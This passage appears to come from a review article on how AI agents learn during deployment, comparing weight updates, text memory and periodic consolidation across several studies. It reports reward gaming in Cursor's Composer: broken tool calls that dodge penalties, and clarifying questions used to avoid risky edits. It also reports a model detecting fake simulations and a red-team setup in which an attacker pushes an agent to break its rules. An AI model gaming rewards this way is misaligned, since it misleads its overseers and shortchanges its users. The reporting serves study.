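On SWE-bench Lite, where the agent fixes reported problems in software repositories, the 9-billion-parameter model gained 2.9 points and a model three times as large gained 4.9, rising from 57.8% to 62.7%. The larger model had gained little on ALFWorld, where it was already stable. A 4-billion-parameter model rose only from 1.9% to at most 4.8% on ALFWorld with aTTT. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a capable agent stay on course and doesn't teach it new abilities.

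The soap episode fits that reading, but it illustrates the loop better than the fix and is weak evidence about the weighting. With aTTT, the agent carried the first bar to the can at step 9 and finished at step 14. On the usual schedule, it would have trained only once by step 9, and that update would have had no earlier training text to compare with.

The benefit requires extra time and hardware. Running all 140 ALFWorld tasks took 1.9 times as long with aTTT (28.3 minutes) as without it (14.6 minutes). The aTTT run used 16 parallel episodes and trained on separate GPUs, and its running time doesn't account for that extra hardware. A sequential version took 186 minutes.

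Wang and colleagues tested putting the same progress notes in the prompt instead of training on them. The success rate was 49.3%, slightly below that of the baseline agent without training. They suggest that newer observations crowded out the notes in long episodes. The test covers only one way of presenting one kind of note, so it is weak evidence against text memory in general, but it shows that training had an effect that putting the same text in the prompt didn't reproduce.

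The results give less support to training as often as possible. When the 9-billion-parameter model trained on its own messages after every step, it completed 51.0% of the tasks, hardly more than with no training. Training every 2 steps gave 51.9%, every 5 steps 55.7% and every 10 steps 54.5%, though the runs vary enough that the order of the last two means little. Training after every step probably helped so little because consecutive messages contain little new information.

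The system resets the adapter after every episode, so a bad update can spoil only one task. But the reset means the study tests only whether training helps an agent finish its current task, not whether that training would help or harm the agent on later tasks.

### A stream that nobody can repeat

Fallah and colleagues keep their updates from one task to the next. Their system, "continual learning as a service", is built for agents that get only one attempt at each situation. For example, a customer who receives a bad answer won't ask the same question 15 more times. The system therefore can't use GRPO, which needs several attempts at the same task, and has to use a method that can learn from one.

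Two processes run side by side. The first handles incoming scenarios and stores each attempt with its score in a buffer. The second waits until the buffer holds at least 32 examples, draws 32 at random, updates an adapter and loads it into the running model. An update takes 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario takes 30 to 60 seconds, so training adds almost no waiting time, although it occupies a second GPU.

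Unusually, the system uses replay mainly to get more training out of scarce data. It uses each example in several updates and drops it once it reaches a maximum age. The highest maximum age in the reported comparison is 50 updates, or at most about eight minutes of training. Nothing in the buffer is old enough to protect abilities the agent had before the stream began.

In the test, an attacking model gets up to three attempts to make the agent, Qwen3-8B, break one of the rules in its instructions. The attacker learns from feedback after each attempt, and a program checks whether the agent has broken a rule. The untrained agent kept to its rules 54.3% of the time against a single attempt, but only 27.2% of the time against three. Fallah and colleagues chose this task because the attacks keep changing, so one round of training in advance shouldn't be enough.

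The stream has 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. After each group, the researchers save a copy of the agent and test it on all five groups. Let $M_{j,k}$ be the success rate on group $k$ of the copy saved after group $j$. Forward transfer is the average of $M_{j,k}$ over all pairs in which group $k$ comes later than group $j$, so it covers only scenarios that the agent has not yet trained on. Forgetting is

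$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\max_{j \ge k} M_{j,k} - M_{5,k}\right),$$

the average drop from the agent's best result on a group to its result at the end. If the agent once reached 70% on the second group and finishes at 65%, that group contributes 5 points before averaging.

| Method | Forward transfer (%) | Forgetting (points) | Final score, all groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
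| Feedback kept in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The last three rows show methods that train the weights. REINFORCE++ compares an attempt's reward with those of other attempts in general, and PPO compares it with the reward that a second network predicted. SDPO is a form of distillation in which the teacher receives the checking program's feedback and the student doesn't. It did far better than the others, perhaps because the feedback shows what went wrong, while a reward of 0 shows only that the attempt failed.

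Forward transfer is the fairest measure, because the final score includes scenarios the agent has already trained on. Even so, 61.2% against 28.3% is a large difference after at most 80 scenarios, and it is some of the best evidence that an agent can learn something general from a short stream of single attempts.

The comparison with text is less decisive than it looks because it tested only a simple form of memory. That version of the agent kept up to 20,000 tokens of past attacks and their outcomes in its prompt, and dropped the oldest records when it ran out of room. It didn't search for relevant records or turn them into lessons, and it ended up below the agent that learned nothing. A better memory might have done much better. The forgetting column covers only earlier groups of the same task, so an agent could have become worse at programming, or started refusing reasonable requests,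 without any effect on these numbers.

Immediate training did not work well without reuse. When REINFORCE++ used each example for only one update, the final score was 31.2%, barely above the untrained agent's 27.2%. Keeping examples for up to 5 updates raised the score to 35.8%, and keeping them for up to 25 raised it to 43.9%. At 50, training collapsed because too many examples came from a model that no longer resembled the one being trained. SDPO remained stable at 50 and got its best score there.

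The two settings that mattered most were the maximum replay age and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. If the rate was too high, the agent broke down within one or two groups, and if it was too low, the agent hadn't adapted by the end of a group. Fallah and colleagues found good values by hand, running the candidates before the main evaluation. An operator whose stream happens only once can't do that. Constant training removes the need to guess when to train, but the operator must then guess the learning rate and replay age, and a bad guess can ruin the agent.

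### Training only on confident turns

Frequent training is less risky if the system can tell which experience to leave out. Sui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TIMA*, use the model's own uncertainty for this. Whenever a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, so it is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when many seem about equally good. The system averages the entropy over each turn, including the reasoning and the action, and compares that average $E$ with a threshold $E_0$, which it sets at the median of the turns so far. The turn's weight in training is

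$$S = \begin{cases} e^{E_0 - E} & \text{if } E < E_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, a turn with an entropy of 0.4 gets a weight of about 1.22, and a turn with an entropy of 0.7 gets a weight of zero. About half of all turns therefore have no effect on training.

The training changes only a separate module, built on a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. The module reads the task and the latest step and produces eight "memory tokens", which are lists of numbers rather than words. The system inserts these into the main model's input. After each confident turn, it adjusts the module so that its memory tokens make the main model's own output more probable. The weight update lasts from task to task, but it can't overwrite anything in the main model, and an operator can delete the module. The system keeps a bank of these modules and picks one for each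 new task based on the tasks each module has been used for before.

Sui and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which turns to train the module on, using a main model with 7 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, the agent completed 78.1% of tasks when the module trained only on confident turns, 65.7% when it trained on all turns and 48.3% when it trained only on turns the filter rejects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the main model scored 90.3% without the module and 83.9% with a module trained on the rejected turns. There are about as many confident turns as rejected ones, so the amount of training can't explain the difference.

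They also applied the same filtered training directly to an adapter on the main model. On ALFWorld this raised the success rate from 10.9% to 50.6%, although asking the model to reason step by step was enough to raise it to 37.2%. On GSM8K it lowered the score from 90.3% to 89.7%. The separate module did better on both, which suggests that some of the danger of frequent updates comes from making them in the main model.

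About a third of the system's total gain came from updates during use. Before deployment, Sui and colleagues prepare the bank with 300 successful examples per benchmark. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and question answering, the plain model averaged 48.4%, the model with the prepared bank but no further updates averaged 56.9%, and the full system averaged 61.3%. The updates during use took between a fifth and a quarter of the system's running time.

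Confidence is also an imperfect guide to correctness. When a successful and a failed attempt are picked at random, the successful one has lower entropy 66% to 76% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The entropy filter therefore lets some confident mistakes through, and training makes them more probable. For example, an agent stuck in a loop may be very confident in its next move because it has already made that move repeatedly. An entropy threshold might miss this mistake, but the repetition weights in aTTT would catch it. The threshold would in turn catch new, low-confidence mistakes that the repetition weights miss. The two filters could probably work together, but neither can detect a mistake that is both new and confident, which requires feedback from outside the model.

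### Products that retrain within hours

Companies with many users have such feedback. The best-documented case is Cursor, which SpaceXAI has since acquired, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and for each suggestion that it shows, the user either accepts it or doesn't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

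$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Users were mainly spared suggestions that they didn't want.

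A short cycle keeps the data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the model being trained. This matters more here than in supervised fine-tuning because the method estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the reward, and that estimate is valid only for on-policy data. The company therefore has to release each new model to collect more data. Jackson and colleagues add that, for Composer, older data raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

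Live use also avoids the errors of a simulation. Jackson and colleagues write that computers are fairly easy to simulate, but the people directing the agent are not. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can also sometimes detect that a simulated environment is fake.

Cursor described its five-hour update cycle for Composer in March 2026, as Daily Dose of DS reports. Each version must pass tests that include CursorBench, the company's own benchmark. Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but Cursor can release several versions a day.

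The training also went wrong twice. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits had fallen, and they changed the reward.

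A test before each release can miss a gradual decline. If every new version made 1% fewer edits than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but after 30 releases the agent would be making 26% fewer. At one release every five hours, that takes just over six days. An operator who updates often therefore needs to compare each new model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

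Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that every attempt to game the reward exposes a flaw that they can fix. This works if somebody is watching for such attempts. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) treats the same situation as a safety risk, because users' choices, when they decide what a later model trains on, act as a hidden reward that the developer may find hard to control.

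A release cycle can be no shorter than the time users take to give feedback. Composer's users mostly respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Feedback would then arrive less often, but each piece would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished result.

An update cycle that takes only hours can still require a very large number of tasks. Composer's reward signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch, and Cursor collects billions of tokens for it. A coding agent that handles 20 tasks a day at a million tokens each would need 50 days to produce even one billion. Its operator could use Cursor's method only with much longer waits between updates. To update sooner, the operator would have to learn from far fewer examples, as Fallah and colleagues do. Cursor itself doesn't rely only on short cycles.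 It trained a newer model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI on a dataset that included trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, much of it from developers working with agents.

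## The case for leaving the weights alone

An operator without Cursor's traffic can still have an agent learn from a single task by storing what happened as a text note. The agent can use the note on its next task, and a person can read, correct or delete it. Unlike an adapter, the note generally still works when the operator moves to a new base model. It also has no effect on tasks where the harness leaves it out of the context, so a lesson about one repository shouldn't damage the agent's work in another.

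*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of correcting an agent by deleting written guidance. The agent, built on GPT-5.4-mini, shopped in a simulated online store called WebShop with eight written workflows in its context. One workflow advised going to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, but didn't explain what made an item suitable. With all eight workflows, the agent succeeded in 7 of 50 episodes. When the researchers deleted the next-page workflow, it succeeded in 14 and clicked through to the next page 181 times instead of 421. These are single runs, so the exact gain is uncertain. If an operator had trained the same bad habit into an adapter, they would have had to find the data that caused it and retrain, or discard the adapter along with everything else trained into it.

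### Context against weights in four environments

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from Mirtaheri and colleagues, at UC San Diego and Apple, who published it in November 2026. They used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 issues from the xarray repository
- 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps
- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory
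- 44 faulty queries to a financial database, from the benchmark BIRD-Critic

The scoring was prequential, with five task orders per environment and 16 attempts per round.

The text memory in this study was very simple. The harness replayed complete records of earlier attempts, including their results and feedback, in up to about 76,000 tokens of context, without summarising them or searching for relevant ones. The researchers tried four policies for choosing which records to keep. The best one kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records once the space ran out. All context results in the table use that policy. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five orders. SDPO is the distillation method that did best in the CLaaS experiments.

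| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone raised the mean by 20.6 points, and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Even the worst of the four context policies, at 43.5%, beat GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to the best policy added only 2.2 points, which is little compared with the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points on the two means. The benefit is probably real, though, because GRPO raised the mean under all four policies, by as much as 6.3 points.

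For an operator who already keeps good records, training therefore adds only 2.2 points, compared with 8.2 for an agent without memory. If the operator lost 10 successes in all by training the agent, it would take about 122 tasks to make up the loss without memory and about 455 with it.

SDPO on its own left the agent slightly worse than no learning, mostly because success on AppWorld fell by almost 13 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that the teacher has less need to explore because it has already read a successful attempt, and that the student may learn to skip exploration without having the answer. Their SDPO runs also had more attempts per task than the GRPO runs (48 against 32) but fewer training steps (3 against 8), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

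Fallah and colleagues found the opposite in CLaaS, where SDPO far outperformed text memory. That memory was simple, but this can't fully explain the difference, since the memory here was about as simple, though it had nearly four times the capacity. The tasks probably matter more. A repository's tests stay in the same place from one issue to the next, so old records remain useful, whereas the attacks in CLaaS kept changing.

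### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

When its context included records of earlier attempts, the agent almost stopped looking up how the apps' functions work in AppWorld, and it spent fewer turns reading code in xarray. But on the database tasks, it submitted more and more answers without running any queries first. Those records can show how the database is laid out, but not whether a new query is correct.

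GRPO probably restored much of the checking because it rewards outcomes. If attempts that skip a necessary check fail more often than the rest of their group, training makes skipping less likely. A record in the context shows the agent a short route to copy, but nothing penalizes the agent for copying it where it doesn't work.

In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with context alone, it requested $31.25 from each of the three roommates and submitted. In one attempt with context and GRPO, it requested the correct share of $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. All 16 attempts with GRPO succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 without it. However, only 7 of the 16 GRPO attempts included a final check, so checking can't be the whole explanation. Mirtaheri and colleagues also caution that, across their results, they observed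 more checking and more success together but didn't test whether one caused the other.

### Longer streams and fewer attempts

The advantage of text disappeared on the longest stream. Over the 44 database tasks, GRPO alone reached 33.1% and the best context policy 32.7%, effectively a tie. One reason may be that the context fills up. When the harness kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, the context had room for records from only 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier tasks by the end, while training could draw on all of them. But text may be less useful for repairing database queries, however long the stream is.

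Adding GRPO to context may help more on longer task streams. In two further tests, it gained 6.4 points on 32 scikit-learn issues, compared with 4.2 on the 22 xarray issues, and 4.3 points on 64 tasks with a toxicology database, compared with 3.6 on the 44 financial ones. Each of the longer tests used a single task order, so these differences could be chance. A deployed agent may handle thousands of tasks, and these streams are too short to show which approach would be ahead by then.

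The study favours training by giving the agent 32 graded attempts at each task over two rounds, which is rare in real use. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt. Text memory would also work less well with only one, but the loss would be smaller. In the study, it could store one success picked from 32 attempts. An agent with one attempt at each xarray issue would at first succeed only about one time in seven, but it could still store its failures and the feedback on them.

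The study also found that text memory can hurt performance outside the environment it came from. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave an agent in one environment the records that agents had built up in another, with all learning switched off. Records from any of the other three environments raised success on xarray but lowered it on AppWorld. An operator can prevent the harm by keeping a separate memory for each job, but the harness then has to load the right one.

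### Changing the output without training

A model can fail to use information in its context. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents JitRL, a system that avoids this by using stored outcomes to change the probabilities of the agent's next actions directly, while keeping the weights fixed.

After each episode, a language model scores every action by how much it helped. The system stores the situation, the action and a return, which adds the scores of later actions to the action's own score, with less weight the later they come. When the agent next faces a similar situation $s$, the system retrieves about ten matching records. It calculates $\hat V(s)$, the average return over all of them, and $\hat Q(s,a)$, the average over those in which the agent took action $a$. The estimated advantage of that action is

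$$\hat A(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s).$$

Suppose that four of the ten records chose "Marketing" from a menu, with an average return of 2.5, and six chose "Catalog", with an average return of 0. The overall average is 1, so Marketing has an advantage of 1.5 and Catalog has an advantage of −1. After rescaling the advantages, JitRL adds them to the model's logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

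$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta \hat A(s,a).$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the records can override the model. The rule is equivalent to multiplying each action's probability by $e^{\beta \hat A(s,a)}$ and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Li and colleagues prove that this maximizes expected advantage minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning often trains towards the same objective, so JitRL calculates for one situation what training would build into the weights. The proof takes the estimated advantages as given, though, so if the scoring model credits the wrong action, JitRL will make that action more probable.

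The menu choice comes from a real case in which the agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model gave Catalog a score of 0.90 and Marketing 0.70, but the reviews were under Marketing. JitRL changed the scores to 0.40 and 1.40. With only these two options, the probability of choosing Catalog would fall from 55% to 27%. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, changing the scores also worked better than putting the same retrieved information in the prompt. The success rate was 52.3% rather than 48.4% on the administration site, and 57.6% rather than 54.6% on a discussion forum.

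JitRL can't find an action that neither the model nor its records suggest. It also compares situations as text, which works poorly for some tasks, but *Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) matches camera images instead to correct a robot whose weights stay fixed.

### How much does JitRL save?

Li and colleagues report that running JitRL cost $290, less than a thirtieth of the roughly $9,900 it cost to train WebRL, a web agent that learns by reinforcement learning. JitRL also succeeded on 60.0% of 165 web tasks, compared with 46.1% for WebRL. But JitRL used Gemini 2.5 Flash and was scored on the last of five attempts at each task, while WebRL used the older Llama 3.1 70B and did no learning on the test tasks.

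In a fairer test, both systems used the Llama model and learned only from separate practice tasks. WebRL reached 46.1% and JitRL 40.9%, compared with 12.7% for the model on its own. JitRL achieved about 84% of WebRL's improvement for about 2% of the cost. If a success is worth $20, the extra $9,700 for WebRL equals the value of 485 successes. With a lead of 5.2 percentage points, WebRL would need about 9,400 tasks to earn that back.

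JitRL also needed much less experience in the text adventure *Zork I*. With the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 42.1 points over 50 games, while GRPO averaged 16.2. With tuned settings, GRPO reached 40.7, but that took 3,200 games.

Other researchers have had mixed results with JitRL. Zhao and colleagues ran it with GPT-5-mini and got 43.9% on a similar set of web tasks, below the 46.5% of an agent that learned nothing. On ALFWorld's household tasks, JitRL scored 53.3% and that agent 21.6%. But JitRL makes many extra model calls, and its ALFWorld runs cost $196, while fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model for the same benchmark took $24 of GPU time. The two dollar figures cover different models, and the second leaves out the cost of running the trained model. Still, the thirtyfold saving is relative to one expensive training run, and an operator with a cheaper way to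 train might save little or nothing.

### Using a lesson before trusting it

JitRL learns only when an episode ends. StepLearn, from Zhao and colleagues, learns from single steps and keeps two copies of each lesson. The agent can use one copy immediately, but the system deletes it when the episode ends. The other copy stays hidden from the agent while the system tests it on later episodes.

To make a test possible, each lesson contains a prediction. One lesson from a shopping site applied when the agent wanted account information and was on the home page. It advised clicking the "My Account" link, and predicted that the page address would change and the task would move forward. An error message would count against it. Whenever the agent later takes the same type of action in a similar setting, the system records the prediction beforehand, and a program compares it with what happens. Each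 later episode counts only once. If $n$ episodes give a clear result and $n^+$ of them support the lesson, the agent can use it in all later episodes once

$$n^+ \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n^+}{n} \ge 0.67.$$

Two supporting episodes out of two are enough, but two out of three fall just short.

StepLearn separates the decision to use a lesson now from the decision to keep it for later, which a weight update combines. A workaround for a server outage can help with the agent's next command without automatically affecting its work next month. An adapter can also go through a trial before release, but it passes or fails as a whole, while StepLearn can accept one lesson and reject another from the same day.

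With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn completed 59.9% of the web tasks, compared with 46.5% without learning, and 84.0% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 21.6%. Preventing the agent from using new lessons within the same episode lowered success by 0.9 to 6.6 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Removing the safeguards that retire unhelpful lessons lowered it by 2.9 to 7.6 points. In one run without these safeguards, success dropped from 81.3% to 67.9% between the fourth and fifth rounds, so lessons still need to be monitored after they pass their test.

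The lessons may not account for the whole gain of over 62 points on ALFWorld. The agent also had a scratchpad and written guidance on how to find and move objects, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test it with all learning removed. No single part of the system contributed more than 7.6 points there.

StepLearn also outperformed trained models, but these weren't strong baselines. On ALFWorld, the Qwen model completed 58.5% of tasks after fine-tuning and 66.4% without it. The training data included failed attempts as well as successful ones.

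A lesson can also predict correctly without giving good advice. Clicking a link nearly always changes the page address, so a lesson that predicts this may pass without being useful. The system matches lessons to episodes by setting and type of action, so an episode can count as support for a lesson even if the agent didn't follow its advice. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether following a lesson causes better results.

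### Text memory decays too

Raw records take up a lot of context, so many memory systems turn them into short lessons and rewrite those lessons as new experience comes in. Zhang and colleagues found that this can make an agent worse, even when all the experience is correct. They call the process consolidation, but it changes only text, not weights.

Their main experiment uses ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid becomes another. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, showed it the correct solutions one by one, and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19. The paper mostly gives this success rate as 54%, but its abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate, which was about 46%. When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions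 at once, it solved 18.

The fall from 100% exaggerates the damage. A model doesn't solve the same puzzle every time, so its score on puzzles chosen because it solved them once will fall on a second try, with or without memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test ten times on 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of writing lessons and 38.5% after ten passes. The 20-point loss is still a bad result, because the memory was built from correct answers.

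Stronger models had the same problem. Four recent models, run as coding agents with full control over their own notes, all improved at first and then declined. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher than it did without memory (48% against 40%), and GLM 5.2 was back where it started. GPT-5.5 had fallen from a starting score of 78% to 68%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 28% to 18%. Some decline from the peak is expected, because the peak is the best of several noisy scores, but that can't explain why two models ended well below where they started.

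*Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a summary by lead researcher Zhang, traces how one lesson about recolouring the largest object in a grid changed over repeated updates. After one round, the lesson included maximum size as an example of what to look for. After 50 rounds, the lesson was to find the objects with the highest value of some unnamed numeric attribute. Each version is based on the one before, so later rewrites can't restore a detail that has dropped out.

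Zhang and colleagues then limited each update to one new puzzle and its correct solution. They reported the model's scores after 400 steps.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its memory | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Write lessons and rewrite old ones | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
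| Keep the raw solutions | 76.6 |

The paper reports no repeated runs for the three variants without rewriting, so small differences in their scores mean little. But rewriting lessons did a lot of harm, while deleting them did no apparent harm. Updating less often also helped. The model scored 59.0% when it rewrote its lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after every one. Even lessons it never rewrote did worse than the raw solutions, so some information was already missing from the first version.

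Zhang and colleagues advise operators to keep raw records and to write lessons selectively, not after every task. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91.1% of tasks with raw records in its context, between 57.1% and 75.3% with three systems that write lessons, and 51.6% with no memory. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with one of the lesson-writing systems, at 74%, compared with 70% for the best use of raw records. Raw records also keep growing, and the researchers accept that an agent can't accumulate them forever.

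These results are a serious problem for agents that constantly rewrite their notes, but less of one for the view that operators should leave the weights alone. The context policies that beat GRPO in the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed raw records without rewriting them. An operator who never trains still has to decide when to turn records into lessons.

The results also don't show that weights would hold the same lessons better, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train any. The damage to the written lessons differs from forgetting in a trained model. Mixing different types of task in one update made the written lessons worse, while mixing older material into training usually protects a model from forgetting. Forgetting also removes an ability, whereas the rewritten notes gained false rules, which the agent then followed. Training on those notes would put the false rules into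 the weights. An operator who has kept the raw records can rebuild the notes from them or train on the records themselves.

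## The case for gathering experience and consolidating it in rounds

An operator who keeps the raw records can use both notes and training. Notes give the agent much of the benefit on its next task. Meanwhile, the records accumulate, and the operator periodically trains the model on the lessons that have held up. On this view, the agent loses little by waiting for training because it has the notes, and the delay gives the operator time to find out which lessons will last.

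As a rough example, suppose half of a coding agent's new lessons come from passing conditions, such as a server outage, and half describe something permanent about the repository. On the first day, nobody can tell them apart, so training then would put one transient lesson into the weights for every permanent one. Suppose that a week later, 95% of the permanent lessons still work but only 10% of the transient ones do. A lesson that still works is then permanent with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the operator waits the week and trains only on lessons that still work, the training data will contain about one transient lesson for every nine or ten permanent ones.

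### Two memory systems

The idea of separating fast and slow learning comes from neuroscience. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) wanted to explain why damage to the hippocampus can destroy recent memories and leave old ones intact. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed no better than chance when tested afterward, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better. In some human patients, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

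In one theory, the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an event quickly, then reactivates the memory many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where connections change slightly each time. Eventually the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus.

To show why slow learning might be useful, they took a small neural network that had learned facts about plants and animals, and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. Its answers about other birds suffered most. When they mixed the penguin facts with the older material, it learned more slowly and with very little interference.

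This is a better argument for replay than for delay, because an operator could mix old material into an update after every task. But updating that often would require much more replay. If each update needs 1,000 old examples to protect the agent's abilities, then learning 50 lessons one at a time takes 50,000 replayed examples, compared with 1,000 for learning them in one round.

### When consolidation should stop

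The penguin facts were always true, while much of an agent's experience is partly accidental. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, studied what happens then. In their model, a "teacher" stands for the environment and produces an output $y$ for each input, with some random noise. A "notebook" stores $P$ examples, as the hippocampus might. A "student" stands for the neocortex and learns to make predictions $\hat y$ from repeated replays of the notebook. There are two errors to watch:

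$$E_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2, \qquad E_{\text{general}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat y)^2\big].$$

The first is the average error on the stored examples, and the second is the expected error on a new example from the teacher.

As replay continued, the student got better at reproducing the stored examples. Without noise, it also got better at predicting new ones. With some noise, its predictions on new examples improved at first and then got worse, because it had begun to learn the noise. In very noisy environments, any replay could do harm. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that consolidation should stop when more would harm generalisation, and that the remaining details should stay in the notebook. One way to find that point is to hold back about a tenth of the examples and stop training when the error on them starts to rise. The operator applies the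 same principle after training by running an acceptance test.

They give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. She should consolidate the fact that fresh strawberries taste sweet, but not the fact that her father's shirt was the same colour as the strawberries. An arbitrary fact can still be worth consolidating if it is reliable, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The coding agent should likewise consolidate the odd test setting, which is arbitrary but reliable, but not a workaround for a server outage, even if it used the workaround 20 times that afternoon. An operator who trained on whatever the agent did most often would wrongly consolidate the workaround.

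The notebook helped most when experience was limited, and hardly at all when the student had plenty of data. That may be why Cursor can train almost directly on its huge stream of user interactions, while an agent serving one team would gain more from a store of past experience. But the student was a small linear network, and Sun and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

### The engineering argument

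*Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-system idea to agents. Its design has a core model, a working memory (the context) and a long-term memory outside the weights. While the agent is working, it learns only through these two memories. In quiet periods, the system replays stored experience, trains the core model on it, and compresses or removes memories the agent no longer needs.

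Proponents of consolidating in rounds argue that frequent training exposes a model to interference and unstable optimisation, and can reduce its ability to learn anything new. Each update also needs careful tuning. But if an agent never trains, its memory either keeps growing or loses information through compression. Occasional consolidation is meant to limit both sets of problems.

The paper's claim about interference needs another premise. One update on 100 tasks uses the same experience as ten updates on ten tasks each, and it might do just as much damage. Fewer updates are safer only if each one carries some risk however many tasks it covers, or if a larger and more varied batch is less likely to push the weights in a bad direction. Both seem plausible, but this is a position paper without experiments, so it tests neither.

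Each update has to be checked, and the check takes the same amount of work however many tasks the agent has trained on. This is a firmer reason to train rarely, although *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses it to argue for leaving the weights alone. If the acceptance test has 200 tasks, an agent that trains after every 10 real tasks must run 20 test tasks for each real one. Training after every 1,000 reduces that to one test task for every five real ones.

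Some lessons should probably stay in text however long the operator waits. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of learning as facts change and new subjects arrive, and finds that distillation accumulates knowledge stably but struggles to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handles changed facts better, but noisy rewards can disrupt it. An operator who plans to distil should therefore hesitate to include a fact that may change next month, such as a server's address.

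Dorovatas and colleagues also want the long-term memory to store compressed experience rather than raw records, so that it generalises better. This is risky if a language model compresses the experience, because Zhang and colleagues found that lessons degrade with repeated rewriting.

### How Experience Funnel works

Gao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Funnel*, built a full cycle of this kind for a language-model agent. If $s_k$ stands for the agent's written lessons after round $k$ and $\theta_k$ for its weights, the two take turns:

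$$(s_k, \theta_k) \to s_{k+1} \to \theta_{k+1} \to s_{k+2} \to \theta_{k+2} \to \cdots$$

One round has six steps.

1. The agent works with its current weights and lessons until it has enough records, which the system freezes as a batch.
2. The system looks for patterns that recur across the batch, such as a common mistake and its remedy, and proposes edits to the lessons.
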